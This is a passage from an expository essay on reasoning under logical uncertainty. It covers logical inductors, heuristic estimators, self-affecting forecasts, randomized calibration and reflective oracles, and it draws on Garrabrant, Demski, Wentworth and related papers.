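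A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ alone. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is on the list, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market which paid out only on proofs would price each sentence by its chance of being proved. This market instead values shares using plausible worlds, so a sentence without a proof can keep a probability above zero, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to 1.

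### How the prices are set

The market has to choose prices while traders choose orders that depend on those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues break this circle with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. If $T(V)[\phi]$ is the number of shares of $\phi$ that a trader orders at prices $V$, they adjust each price by

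$$V(\phi)\ \mapsto\ \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi)+T(V)[\phi])\big)$$

This raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. At a fixed point, the trader either orders nothing, buys at one dollar, or sells at zero, and it can't profit from any of these in any world.

Suppose one trader orders $0.8-p$ shares when the price is $p$, and another, who is less optimistic but trades twice as heavily, orders $2(0.5-p)$. Together they order $1.8-3p$ shares, which is zero when the price is 60 cents. This price is the weighted average of 80 and 50 cents, with the second trader given twice the weight.

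The full algorithm has three parts. *Budgeter* scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed budget in any plausible world. *TradingFirm* combines the budgeted traders into a single trader, including more of them each day, so that if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too. *MarketMaker* then searches for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Its total gain therefore stays below a dollar, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

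Most proofs that such a market reasons well show that a trader could profit forever from any lasting fault in the prices. For instance, the prices can't swing endlessly as Emmy's beliefs about π did. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. So every price settles to a limit, and these limits obey all the rules of probability. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because a program can compute each day's prices but no program can compute the limits.

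A logical inductor can also assign high probabilities to true statements long before they are proved. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run as its input $n$ grows, and its output is always 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take centuries to check when $n$ is large. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the $n$th statement on day $n$ still approaches 1, long before anyone could run the program on that input. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

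### The Benford test

An agent has no pattern of this sort to use when a statement looks random. In the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, each number is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The fifth has 19,729 digits. A computer can still use logarithms to find the first digit of the sixth, but for the seventh, the same method requires the logarithm of 2 to more than $10^{19{,}727}$ decimal places. What probability should an agent give to the claim that the seventh number begins with 1?

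An answer of 1/9, on the ground that there are nine possible first digits, ignores something easy to learn about powers of two. Doubling a number makes it one digit longer exactly when it begins with 5 or more, and the result then begins with 1. So exactly one power of two of each length begins with 1. Since $2^{1000}$ has 302 digits, 301 of the first thousand powers of two begin with 1. In the long run the share is

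$$\log_{10}2\approx 0.301$$

Benford's law describes the first digits of many collections of numbers, and predicts that about 30.1 per cent of those digits are 1. A theory of logical uncertainty passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the statement that such a number begins with 1 approaches 0.301 as the numbers become too large to compute. If the first digits do follow Benford's law, an agent that assigns 30.1 per cent has an average surprise of 0.88 bits per statement. An agent that assigns 1/9, treating all nine digits as equally likely, averages 1.07 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by assigning 50 per cent.

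Logical inductors pass the test on one condition. Garrabrant and colleagues define a sequence of statements as pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if the share of true statements tends to $p$ in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient method could pick out, including methods that use the market's own prices. The subsequences may also be fuzzy, with some statements counting for more than others. They prove that if an efficient program can write down the statements, and each is eventually decidable, then

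$$\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)\to p$$

The theorem does not prove that the first digits of this tower of powers are pseudorandom. Nobody knows a feasible way to predict them, but one might exist. If it does, a logical inductor would have to learn to use it.

### What an inductor knows about its own beliefs

Since the prices come from a program, there are arithmetical sentences about them, and the market sets prices for those sentences too. The introspection theorem concerns whether a logical inductor knows its current probabilities. Take any sequence of statements $\phi_n$ that an efficient program can write down, and lower and upper limits $a_n$ and $b_n$, which may depend continuously on the prices. Choose any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero. Then there are errors $\varepsilon_n$, which also shrink to zero, such that

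$$\text{if } a_n+\delta_n<\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)<b_n-\delta_n,\ \text{ then }\ \mathbb P_n(\text{“}a_n<\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)<b_n\text{”})>1-\varepsilon_n$$

If $\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)$ lies outside the limits by more than $\delta_n$, the inductor assigns a probability below $\varepsilon_n$ to the claim that it lies between them. So if an inductor assigns $\phi_n$ a probability of 75 per cent and $n$ is large enough, it will be nearly certain that this probability is between 70 and 80 per cent. If the probability is extremely close to 80 per cent, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the inductor can identify which side of 80 it is on.

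That gap protects the inductor from paradox. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you are certain either way then, you will be wrong. The inductor's probabilities for a sequence of such claims about itself approach 80 per cent, so closely that no efficient trader can determine whether they are just above or just below it.

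Other theorems concern the inductor's later beliefs. Let $f(n)$ be some later day that is not too hard to calculate. Then the difference between today's probability and the expected later one shrinks to zero:

$$\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)-\mathbb E_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}\big)\to 0$$

Here $\mathbb E_n$ is the inductor's expected value on day $n$. In the long run, the inductor can't assign a claim a probability of 30 per cent while its expected value for the probability it will assign next month is 60 per cent.

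The self-trust theorem goes further. Let $I_n$ be a softened yes-or-no signal, which is 0 if the later probability of $\phi_n$ is at most $p_n$, 1 if it exceeds $p_n$ by at least a small margin $\delta_n$, and in between otherwise. Write $\mathbb 1(\phi_n)$ for a quantity that is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\mathbb E_n\big(\mathbb 1(\phi_n)\cdot I_n\big)\ \gtrsim\ p_n\cdot\mathbb E_n(I_n)$$

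where $\gtrsim$ means that the left side may fall short of the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero. Roughly, if you ask the inductor how likely a claim is, supposing that it will later give it more than 95 per cent, it answers at least 95 per cent, even if it thinks the claim unlikely today. The softened signal is essential. With a sharp one the theorem would be false, because the inductor knows that its later self will misjudge some paradoxical claims.

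There are two reasons to be cautious in applying this theorem to Emmy. First, if the inductor's probability that it will later assign a high probability approaches zero as $n$ grows, both sides of the inequality also approach zero and the theorem gives almost no information. Second, $\mathbb P_{f(n)}$ is what the algorithm would output on day $f(n)$ if it ran correctly. Emmy's later beliefs come from a brain that illness or a colleague might have altered by then, and her trust in them should depend on how likely that is.

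An inductor can also represent uncertainty that no amount of time will remove. Suppose a program never stops but the axioms can't prove this. The inductor never becomes certain that the program runs forever, but for any computable function $f$, the probability it assigns at time $n$ to the program stopping within $f(n)$ steps approaches zero as $n$ grows. Similarly, it comes to believe that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with up to $f(n)$ symbols, but stays uncertain whether arithmetic is consistent, which would rule out such proofs of any length.

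### Guarantees without a date

None of these theorems gives a day by which the inductor's beliefs will be good. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the properties hold only in the limit, or with poor bounds on how quickly they arrive, and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. It could therefore give every sentence a probability of 50 per cent for a billion years, as long as its prices after that were those of a logical inductor.

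For the tower of powers, the probabilities could take an extremely long time to approach 0.301. The theorem guarantees that they eventually will, but a trader who relies on earlier results to show that the market is mispriced must wait until someone can determine the first digit of the seventh number. An inductor may learn Benford's law sooner from smaller powers of two, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

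Calibration has a similar weakness. Statements might come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each cluster all true or all false depending on one unpredictable digit of π. A reasoner who gives each statement a probability of 50 per cent is doing as well as possible, but will look badly calibrated near the end of a cluster of a billion true statements. The theorem guarantees only that if the share of truths among statements given about 80 per cent converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. If the share doesn't converge, it keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

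The algorithm's running time is just as discouraging. *MarketMaker* tries candidate prices one after another and checks each against every way of labelling the day's sentences true or false, which for 300 sentences means about $10^{90}$ labellings. The design also gives the reasoner more computing time each day, but Emmy's computing time doesn't grow, and her memory has no room for an ever longer table of prices. Requiring traders to work faster, for example within $n^2$ steps, would make the market faster, but the market would miss more patterns.

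### Predicting a large computation with a small one

A self-model runs into a similar problem with computing time. Suppose an agent tests every hypothesis that fits into a 20-bit program and runs each one for 1,000 steps. It has about a million hypotheses, so the whole test takes about a billion steps. A hypothesis describing a world that contains the agent must therefore predict what a billion-step computation will do, using only 1,000 steps. In general, an agent that gives $t$ steps to each program of $l$ bits needs at least $2^l t$ steps. More computing power lets the agent test more demanding hypotheses, but it also makes the agent's own computation, which those hypotheses must describe, more demanding.

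The agent could instead learn from its past behavior, without examining how it works. Emmy might notice that she usually finishes the accounts by six and predict the same for tonight. But suppose a line in her program switches her off on 29 February, and she has only run for three years, none of them a leap year. She could easily learn this from her source code, but not from her record. A good self-model should be able to use the code where a short argument is enough and the record where the computation is too long to follow.

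Demski and Garrabrant use the term "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for the problem of reasoning about and trusting an agent much more intelligent than oneself. Emmy faces this problem with a wiser successor and with her own later self. She can't work out every conclusion her successor will reach, because she would have to do all of its thinking herself. She has to judge it by features she can check, as a patient judges a surgeon by training and results.

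A consistent formal system rich enough to describe its own proofs can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does, let alone one that accepts stronger axioms. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. The self-trust theorem shows that using probabilities can avoid part of the obstacle, since an inductor can rely on its later beliefs without proving that they are true. But the theorem covers only later beliefs from the same algorithm, so it doesn't show how Emmy could trust a machine that uses a different one.

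### Estimators that can't foresee their own errors

Logical induction describes a reasoner who refines probabilities for every mathematical statement forever, without choosing what to think about. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have the narrower aim of specifying what a reasoner should conclude from the particular calculations it has done. A heuristic estimator, written $\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi)$, would take a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$ and return a best guess at the value of $Y$, without looking for arguments of its own. The algorithm is still hypothetical, and the researchers are trying to work out what rules it should obey.

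*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is the true sum, 78.

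An estimator's estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. If an argument contains a proof that $Y$ is at least zero, the estimate of $Y$ shouldn't be negative. The estimator should also treat two parts of an expression as unrelated until an argument connects them. The 2024 proposal adds a principle of unpredictable errors, which holds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

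The researchers offer two ways to make this precise. "Iterated estimation" says that for any smaller set of arguments $\Pi'$ contained in $\Pi$,

$$\mathbb G\big(\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi')$$

Before the estimator considers the proof about the first digit, its best guess at its later estimate should be 90, although that estimate may be anything from 85.5 to 94.5. The logical inductor has a similar rule about its expected later probabilities, but here the rule should hold exactly and immediately.

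That rule misses some faults. Suppose an estimator reacts twice as strongly as it should, so that after learning a first digit $d$ it answers $90+2(d-4.5)$. Its later estimate still averages 90 over the ten possible digits, so it passes. But whenever its estimate is high, it is too high. "Error orthogonality" catches this by requiring, for any $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ contained in $\Pi$, that

$$\mathbb G\Big(\big(Y-\mathbb G(Y\mid\Pi)\big)\cdot\mathbb G(X\mid\Pi_1)\ \Big|\ \Pi_2\Big)=0$$

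so that no estimate of any quantity $X$ helps to predict the error in the estimate of $Y$. For the overreacting estimator, with $Y$ itself as $X$, the left side is −16.5.

Christiano and colleagues raise two difficulties with their proposal. An estimator could pass the first rule merely by having a special instruction for any question about its own output. It is also hard to check whether a complicated algorithm obeys rules about its estimates of itself. They therefore also consider an objective test, "accuracy", which an estimator passes if its errors average out over a known collection of problems and are unrelated to chosen predictors.

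Accuracy can take a lot of computation. For the problem of estimating the average product of several related quantities that follow bell curves, they prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Nobody knows a fast way to do that. They conjecture that no accurate estimator of any kind is feasible for this problem. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but they leave the general case open. For a different problem, involving the permanent of a matrix, ordinary linear regression gives an estimator that is accurate with respect to three chosen predictors.

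An estimator of this kind would suit the diner better than a logical inductor, because she wants to know what to believe tonight, given the half of the bill she has added up. But she would need a method for turning rough arguments into estimates, and the rules describe such a method but don't provide one.

### What should a finite agent believe today?

Wentworth and Demski disagree about whether a theory of embedded agents should answer her question. In the comments on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth says that the simplest embedded agent is a finite piece of circuitry that takes in information, calculates and makes one decision. He wants a theory of these "one-shot" agents before studying the processes that produce them. People similarly understood that cats pursue goals, and what many of those goals are, long before anyone knew about evolution.

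Demski replies that an agent that isn't logically omniscient can't be expected to get any single decision right, in basically any sense of "right", because it may know all the relevant facts and still not have learned how to respond to them. A theory can instead require that the agent keep moving in the right direction over time. His main example is logical induction, whose probabilities break the ordinary rules of probability on any given day but gradually come to obey them. He also doubts that one-shot agents ever arise without a learning process in their past.

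Wentworth grants much of this, including that a complete theory must cover learning. But he also wants to describe a cat as an agent, even though cats learn only a little and don't live long enough to converge on anything. Demski concedes that a theory about the limit tends to avoid finite problems. He has sometimes described learning as the easy version of the problem and one-shot rationality as the hard one. The neat one-shot theories available, such as those that use reflective oracles, assume unlimited computing power, and he knows of none that handles logical uncertainty in anything like the Bayesian way.

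A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, criticizes both logical induction and AIXI more harshly. Such theories start with a set of practical strategies and recommend a rule that searches through all of them and follows the best, but the rule itself usually isn't practical. In logical induction, the traders must work in polynomial time, but the market that learns from them may take longer. Any real agent is more like one of the traders, so the theory describes only what the agent could gain by being a different kind of system. In the commenter's example, a strong chess player makes moves like those of someone who consults every chess player in the world, but does so without consulting them.

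Another commenter points out that ideal rules can still suggest good methods. A perfect chess program would examine every possible continuation, which is impossible, but programs play well by looking a few moves ahead and roughly judging the resulting positions. The first commenter answers that many procedures approach the same ideal, and the ideal doesn't explain which of them will do well when stopped early. For example, Leibniz's and Madhava's series both converge to π, but after ten terms Leibniz's gives 3.04 and Madhava's gives 3.14159.

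I think the criticism is right about what Emmy can conclude today, and it supports Wentworth's question more than the answers now available. A logical inductor's beliefs on any finite number of days don't affect whether it meets the definition, so Emmy can't use the definition to show that a particular belief is unreasonable this evening. Learning can still be relevant to one-shot beliefs. Suppose the diner remembers 200 bills for which her first rough guess was about 95 pounds, and 60 of them came to more than 100. She can reasonably give tonight's bill a 30 per cent chance of exceeding 100 pounds. She can use this figure at once, but she has it only because she learned from earlier bills, and she still has to decide which of those were similar enough to count. If she is paying for a party of twelve tonight, perhaps none of the earlier bills were similar enough.

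## Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast, like the traffic service's, can change what it predicts, whereas the diner's guess at her total doesn't change the prices on her bill.

The extreme case is Demski and Garrabrant's construction crew, which sets out to disprove the map of its own road. Suppose the road can pass north or south of a hill, and the crew builds it on whichever side the map doesn't show. No map that the crew reads can be right, even if the mapmaker knows what the crew will do. She can still make a correct prediction if she hides it from the crew, for example by writing "south" in a sealed diary after publishing a map that shows north.

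A prediction can change what it predicts when the people it describes can see it, but the predictor's knowledge alone doesn't cause this problem. An embedded agent can't always avoid the problem by keeping her prediction to herself, because her beliefs are physical states of her brain and somebody might read those too.

The drivers who jam the ring road aren't hostile, and it helps that their reaction, unlike the crew's, can vary in degree.

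### Fixed points

Suppose a traffic service announces a probability $p$ that the ring road will jam at five o'clock. Once drivers have read the forecast, the true probability is

$$f(p)=0.9-0.8p$$

If the service announces a 90 per cent chance of a jam, most drivers stay away and the chance falls to 18 per cent. If it then announces 18 per cent, they come back and the chance rises to 76 per cent. The forecast is accurate only if $p=f(p)$, so $1.8p=0.9$ and $p=0.5$. A prediction that remains correct after the world has reacted to it is a fixed point of $f$.

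Here, the accurate forecast leaves the service more uncertain about the jam than an inaccurate one could. When it announces 50 per cent, it has one bit of uncertainty. If it announced 90 per cent and privately knew that the real chance was 18 per cent, it would have only 0.68 bits.

A fixed point can also be hard to find. If the service starts at 90 per cent and keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting chance of a jam, it gets 18, 76, 30 and 66 per cent, with each miss a fifth smaller than the last. If drivers react more sharply, so that the chance is $1.1-1.2p$, cut off at 0 and 1, the fixed point is still 50 per cent. But a service that starts at 60 per cent then gets 38, 64 and 33, and eventually alternates between 0 and 100. In the comments on Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Demski objects that basic game theory analyses equilibria, but a reasoner has to find one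 somehow.

If $f$ is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. At $p=0$ the true probability can't be below the forecast, and at $p=1$ it can't be above it, so the two must be equal for some $p$ from 0 to 1. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's theorem, which logical induction also uses to set its prices.

There may be several fixed points. Suppose a forecast of a petrol shortage makes people fill their tanks early, and the chance of a shortage becomes

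$$f(p)=3p^2-2p^3$$

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the service announces 0, nobody hurries to the pumps and there is no shortage. If it announces 1, everybody does and the pumps run dry. Both forecasts are exactly right and have an average surprise of zero, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one that avoids the shortage. Demski comments that much of a map's usefulness comes from its effects on the territory, and that whoever chooses the map has to consider those effects to avoid catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies.

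If the reaction is discontinuous, there may be no fixed point. Suppose drivers avoid the ring road if the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50 per cent, and the actual chance is then 10 per cent. If the forecast is lower, they take the ring road and the chance is 90 per cent. No announced forecast is accurate. Even a forecast of 50 per cent leads to a 10 per cent chance.

### Randomized calibration

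The service might try tossing a coin to decide between announcing 40 and 60 per cent. This helps only if the outcome can't depend on the result of the toss. If drivers hear the forecast before they set out, the road will still jam nine times in ten after a forecast of 40 per cent and one time in ten after a forecast of 60.

Statisticians reached this point through a debate about calibration. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. David Oakes replied in 1985 with *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. According to *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008), Oakes showed that any forecasting system which gives a forecast after every possible history is badly calibrated on some sequence of outcomes. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) lists Dawid's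 comment on Oakes's paper, published in the same journal, as "The impossibility of inductive inference".

In a simple sequence of this kind, a jam occurs on exactly the days when its forecast probability is below 50 per cent. A fixed rule produces one definite forecast from the record of past days, so anyone who knows the rule can work out today's forecast and arrange the opposite.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every sequence. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the opponent in this setting may see everything the forecaster does except her randomization. He can know her method, her past forecasts and the probabilities she will use to draw today's, but he must choose today's outcome without knowing which forecast she draws. If he sees the draw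 first, calibration is impossible again.

A simple method shows why the draw has to stay hidden. The forecaster announces only multiples of 10 per cent. For each figure she keeps a running error, the number of jams on the days when she announced it minus the number expected at that figure. This error can't be negative at 0 per cent or positive at 100 per cent. So there are always two neighbouring figures where the lower one's error is zero or positive and the upper one's is zero or negative.

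Suppose there have been three jams too many on 40 per cent days and one too few on 50 per cent days. She announces 50 with probability 3/4 and 40 with probability 1/4. Let $y$ be 1 if the road jams today and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from a term that never exceeds 1, the expected change in the sum of her squared errors is

$$2\left[\tfrac14\cdot 3\,(y-0.4)+\tfrac34\cdot(-1)(y-0.5)\right]=0.15$$

The $y$ cancels, so the opponent can't affect this growth. If he saw the draw and jammed the road only after a forecast of 40, the figure would be 1.65. She can make her long-run calibration error as small as she likes by using steps smaller than 10 per cent.

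Gupta and Ramdas prove that, in general, a randomized forecaster can't guarantee that her error will shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ days. They also show that she needs no randomness if she may announce two nearby figures and have judges use whichever is closer to the outcome. In the example, she would announce both 40 and 50. If the road jams, judges count the day under 50, which reduces the shortfall there from 1 to 0.5. If it doesn't, they count it under 40, which reduces the excess there from 3 to 2.6. With two figures, the error shrinks as fast as $1/T$.

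Forecasters also don't need to randomize against continuous tests. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) considers a sceptic who bets against each forecast. If a tiny change in the forecast can cause only a tiny change in the bet, the forecaster can choose a forecast at which the sceptic expects no gain. Logical induction requires traders' orders to vary continuously with prices for the same reason. If the tests are discontinuous, slightly randomizing the forecasts is often enough.

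*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) gives both a negative and a positive reading of Foster and Vohra's result. The negative reading is that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the same test as an expert who knows the true process, so passing it is weak evidence of expertise. The positive reading is that a forecaster can predict long-run frequencies without assuming anything about where the data come from, which is valuable to an agent that can't rely on realizability.

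It doesn't solve the traffic service's problem, because drivers hear the forecast before they choose a route. Wentworth suggests randomizing the recommendations, so that different drivers receive different advice. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two equally good roads, and the service sends each driver to one of them at random. About 500 will take each road, typically give or take 16, and the service can announce this in advance. Since both roads are about equally busy, no driver gains by ignoring the advice. But the service succeeds by changing what drivers do, and the mapmaker can't change what the hostile crew does.

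### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) extended the use of randomness from single forecasts to predictions about every program at once. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. Usually an oracle for one class of programs can't answer questions about programs that use the oracle itself. Answering those questions requires a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may use the same oracle.

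A query consists of a program $M$, which may toss coins, and a fraction $p$. It asks whether the probability that $M$ outputs 1 is greater than $p$. For programs that are sure to finish with a 0 or a 1, the oracle $O$ must obey two conditions:

$$P(M\text{ outputs }1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O\text{ answers yes}$$

$$P(M\text{ outputs }1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O\text{ answers no}$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes. It randomizes separately for each call, so two programs that make the same query can get different answers.

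Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and the program would never output 1. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is therefore $q=0.5$. If the threshold in the query were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7.

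The drivers who defeated every forecast show why random answers make consistency possible. Suppose they ask the oracle each day whether the chance of a jam is greater than 50 per cent, then avoid the ring road after a yes and take it after a no. If the oracle says yes with probability $q$, the chance of a jam is $0.9(1-q)+0.1q$, or $0.9-0.8q$. At $q=0.5$ the chance is exactly 50 per cent, which is when the oracle may answer at random. Random answers let the chance take any value between 10 and 90 per cent, whereas the service had no fixed point because it lacked the values in between.

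Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by applying this idea to all queries together. They start with a table that lists a chance of a yes for every query and a chance of outputting 1 for every program, then define which tables may follow it. To get the new answers, they compare each program's entry with $p$, allowing any chance from 0 to 1 where the two are equal. To get a program's new entry, they run it for one step and average over what may happen next. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that permit a range of results, guarantees that some table may follow itself. The answers in that table form a reflective oracle.

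### Agents that model one another

If Emmy predicts a friend by running his program while he predicts her by running hers, neither finishes. A reflective oracle lets each ask it about the other instead of running the other's program.

Suppose they want to meet at one of two cafés, the harbour café (action 0) or the station café (action 1), and each gains 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Let $u(a)$ be the gain Emmy expects from action $a$. She defines a program $E$ that models her world and outputs 1 with probability

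$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

The probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above 0.5 exactly when the station is the better choice, so she asks the oracle whether it is above 0.5 and goes to the station if the answer is yes. Her model of the world includes her friend, but his whole decision is also a single call to the oracle, so modelling him takes only a few steps. Their programs refer to each other, which the recursion theorem permits.

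Here $E$'s probability equals the chance that her friend goes to the station. The oracle can be consistent in three ways: both go to the harbour, both go to the station, or each chooses at random with equal chances. These are the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If her friend owes her money and wants to avoid her, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Emmy's friend is part of the world in the same way as the café, whereas ordinary game theory has to list the players separately from the world they act in.

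The oracle therefore settles which equilibrium the players reach. If Emmy's oracle favours the harbour and her friend's favours the station, they will miss each other, though neither has reasoned incorrectly. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They consider it more sensible for a single agent that models both itself and its surroundings, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

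*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to restore realizability among agents that learn about one another. Realizability can fail because an agent's best response to its beliefs may be a strategy that those beliefs exclude. For example, suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best response is another strategy of that kind. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

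In 2016, Leike and colleagues built a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully state or prove a solution to the original problem, and they supply one. The agents built on this result, including versions of AIXI that predict themselves, still need the oracle.

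### Approximating an oracle

No program can be a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one in the limit. Their construction builds longer and longer tables of answers:

1. Put all possible queries in a list. At stage $k$, consider only the first $k$ queries, and allow only multiples of $2^{-k}$ as the chance of a yes.
2. Run each program in those queries for at most $k$ steps, using the table in place of the oracle. Reject the table if these short runs already show that one of its answers breaks the rule.
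3. If the table survives, add the next query and adjust each earlier chance by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If no such extension survives, go back and try a different table.

A reflective oracle exists, so at least one line of tables can be extended forever. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search returns to any given stage only finitely often. The answer to each query therefore eventually settles, which makes the oracle limit computable.

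Such an oracle can't solve the halting problem. A program might output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise run forever. For any $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5, the extended rule allows the oracle to give either answer, so its answers don't reveal which programs halt.

The approximation is still far beyond what any physical agent could compute. At stage 10, when the table covers only ten queries, there are about $10^{30}$ possible tables. A reflective oracle removes the traffic service's difficulty by assuming that the diner's does not arise. Wyeth and Hutter, who admire this approach to embeddedness, call its need for unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

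### One kind of probability or two?

In the comments on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Demski suspects that the oracle's 50 per cent chance of saying yes to the contrary program may be fundamentally different from a coin's 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The coin's probability expresses uncertainty, whereas the oracle has to randomize because the program would falsify any definite answer. He grants that reflective oracles rescue probability theory to some extent, but thinks that self-reference may call for a different logic, in which some statements are neither simply true nor simply false.

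Wentworth is more confident that the right answer will look like probability. He thinks the field lacks an interpretation of probability that covers both uncertainty and the randomness in game theory, and he expects to find one by studying how agents discard information. In his example, an agent rolls two dice, sees the result, and must then forget everything about the total while remembering as much as possible about the dice. He claims that the agent must randomize its own beliefs to do this. Demski replies that he doesn't yet see why.

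Wentworth is right about the dice. A total of two can only come from a double one. If the agent's memory were a fixed function of the roll and revealed nothing about the total, it would have to be the same after every roll as after a double one, so it would record nothing. Another commenter describes a random method that works. For each possible total except the real one, the agent picks a random pair of dice values that gives it. For the real total, it uses the real pair. It then stores the list of eleven pairs. The list reveals nothing about the total but keeps 1.9 of the 5.2 bits in the original roll, the most that any method could keep without revealing the total.

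So an agent can need randomness even when nothing reacts to its beliefs. That supports Wentworth's programme, but it doesn't show that randomness and uncertainty are the same. A single forecast can involve both. Suppose the traffic service thinks it equally likely that drivers follow $0.9-0.8p$ or a weaker reaction, $0.7-0.2p$. The average is $0.8-0.5p$, so it should announce 53 per cent. A month of observation might show which reaction is correct and move the forecast to 50 or 58 per cent. After that, further study of an unchanged reaction wouldn't move the forecast, because any other number would be inconsistent with how drivers react to it.

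Demski agrees that a theory designed for ordinary cases sometimes turns out to handle self-reference. His examples are logical induction and the philosopher Hartry Field's work on vague words such as "heap", which led to a theory of self-referential truth. But logical induction does without the Bayesian framework, and Field's theory does without classical logic.

### Beliefs that undermine themselves

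Philosophers have examined similar cases in which even an unpublished belief affects the facts. Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) argues that such cases can make it rational to break the rules of probability. Let $C$ be the claim "Emmy gives $C$ a probability below 50 per cent", and measure the inaccuracy of a belief by the square of its distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. If she gives $C$ exactly 50 per cent, then $C$ is false and her error is 0.25. No other probability for $C$ gives a smaller error. Since $C$ is false, the most accurate probability for "not $C$" is 100 per cent, which adds no error. The rules of probability require her to give "not $C$" 50 per cent instead, which doubles her total error to 0.5.

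The argument works only if Emmy can act on exact knowledge of her own probabilities. A logical inductor avoids the conflict in the limit because it never learns exactly which side of 50 per cent its probability falls on. Another response is to let Emmy hold a range of probabilities for $C$.

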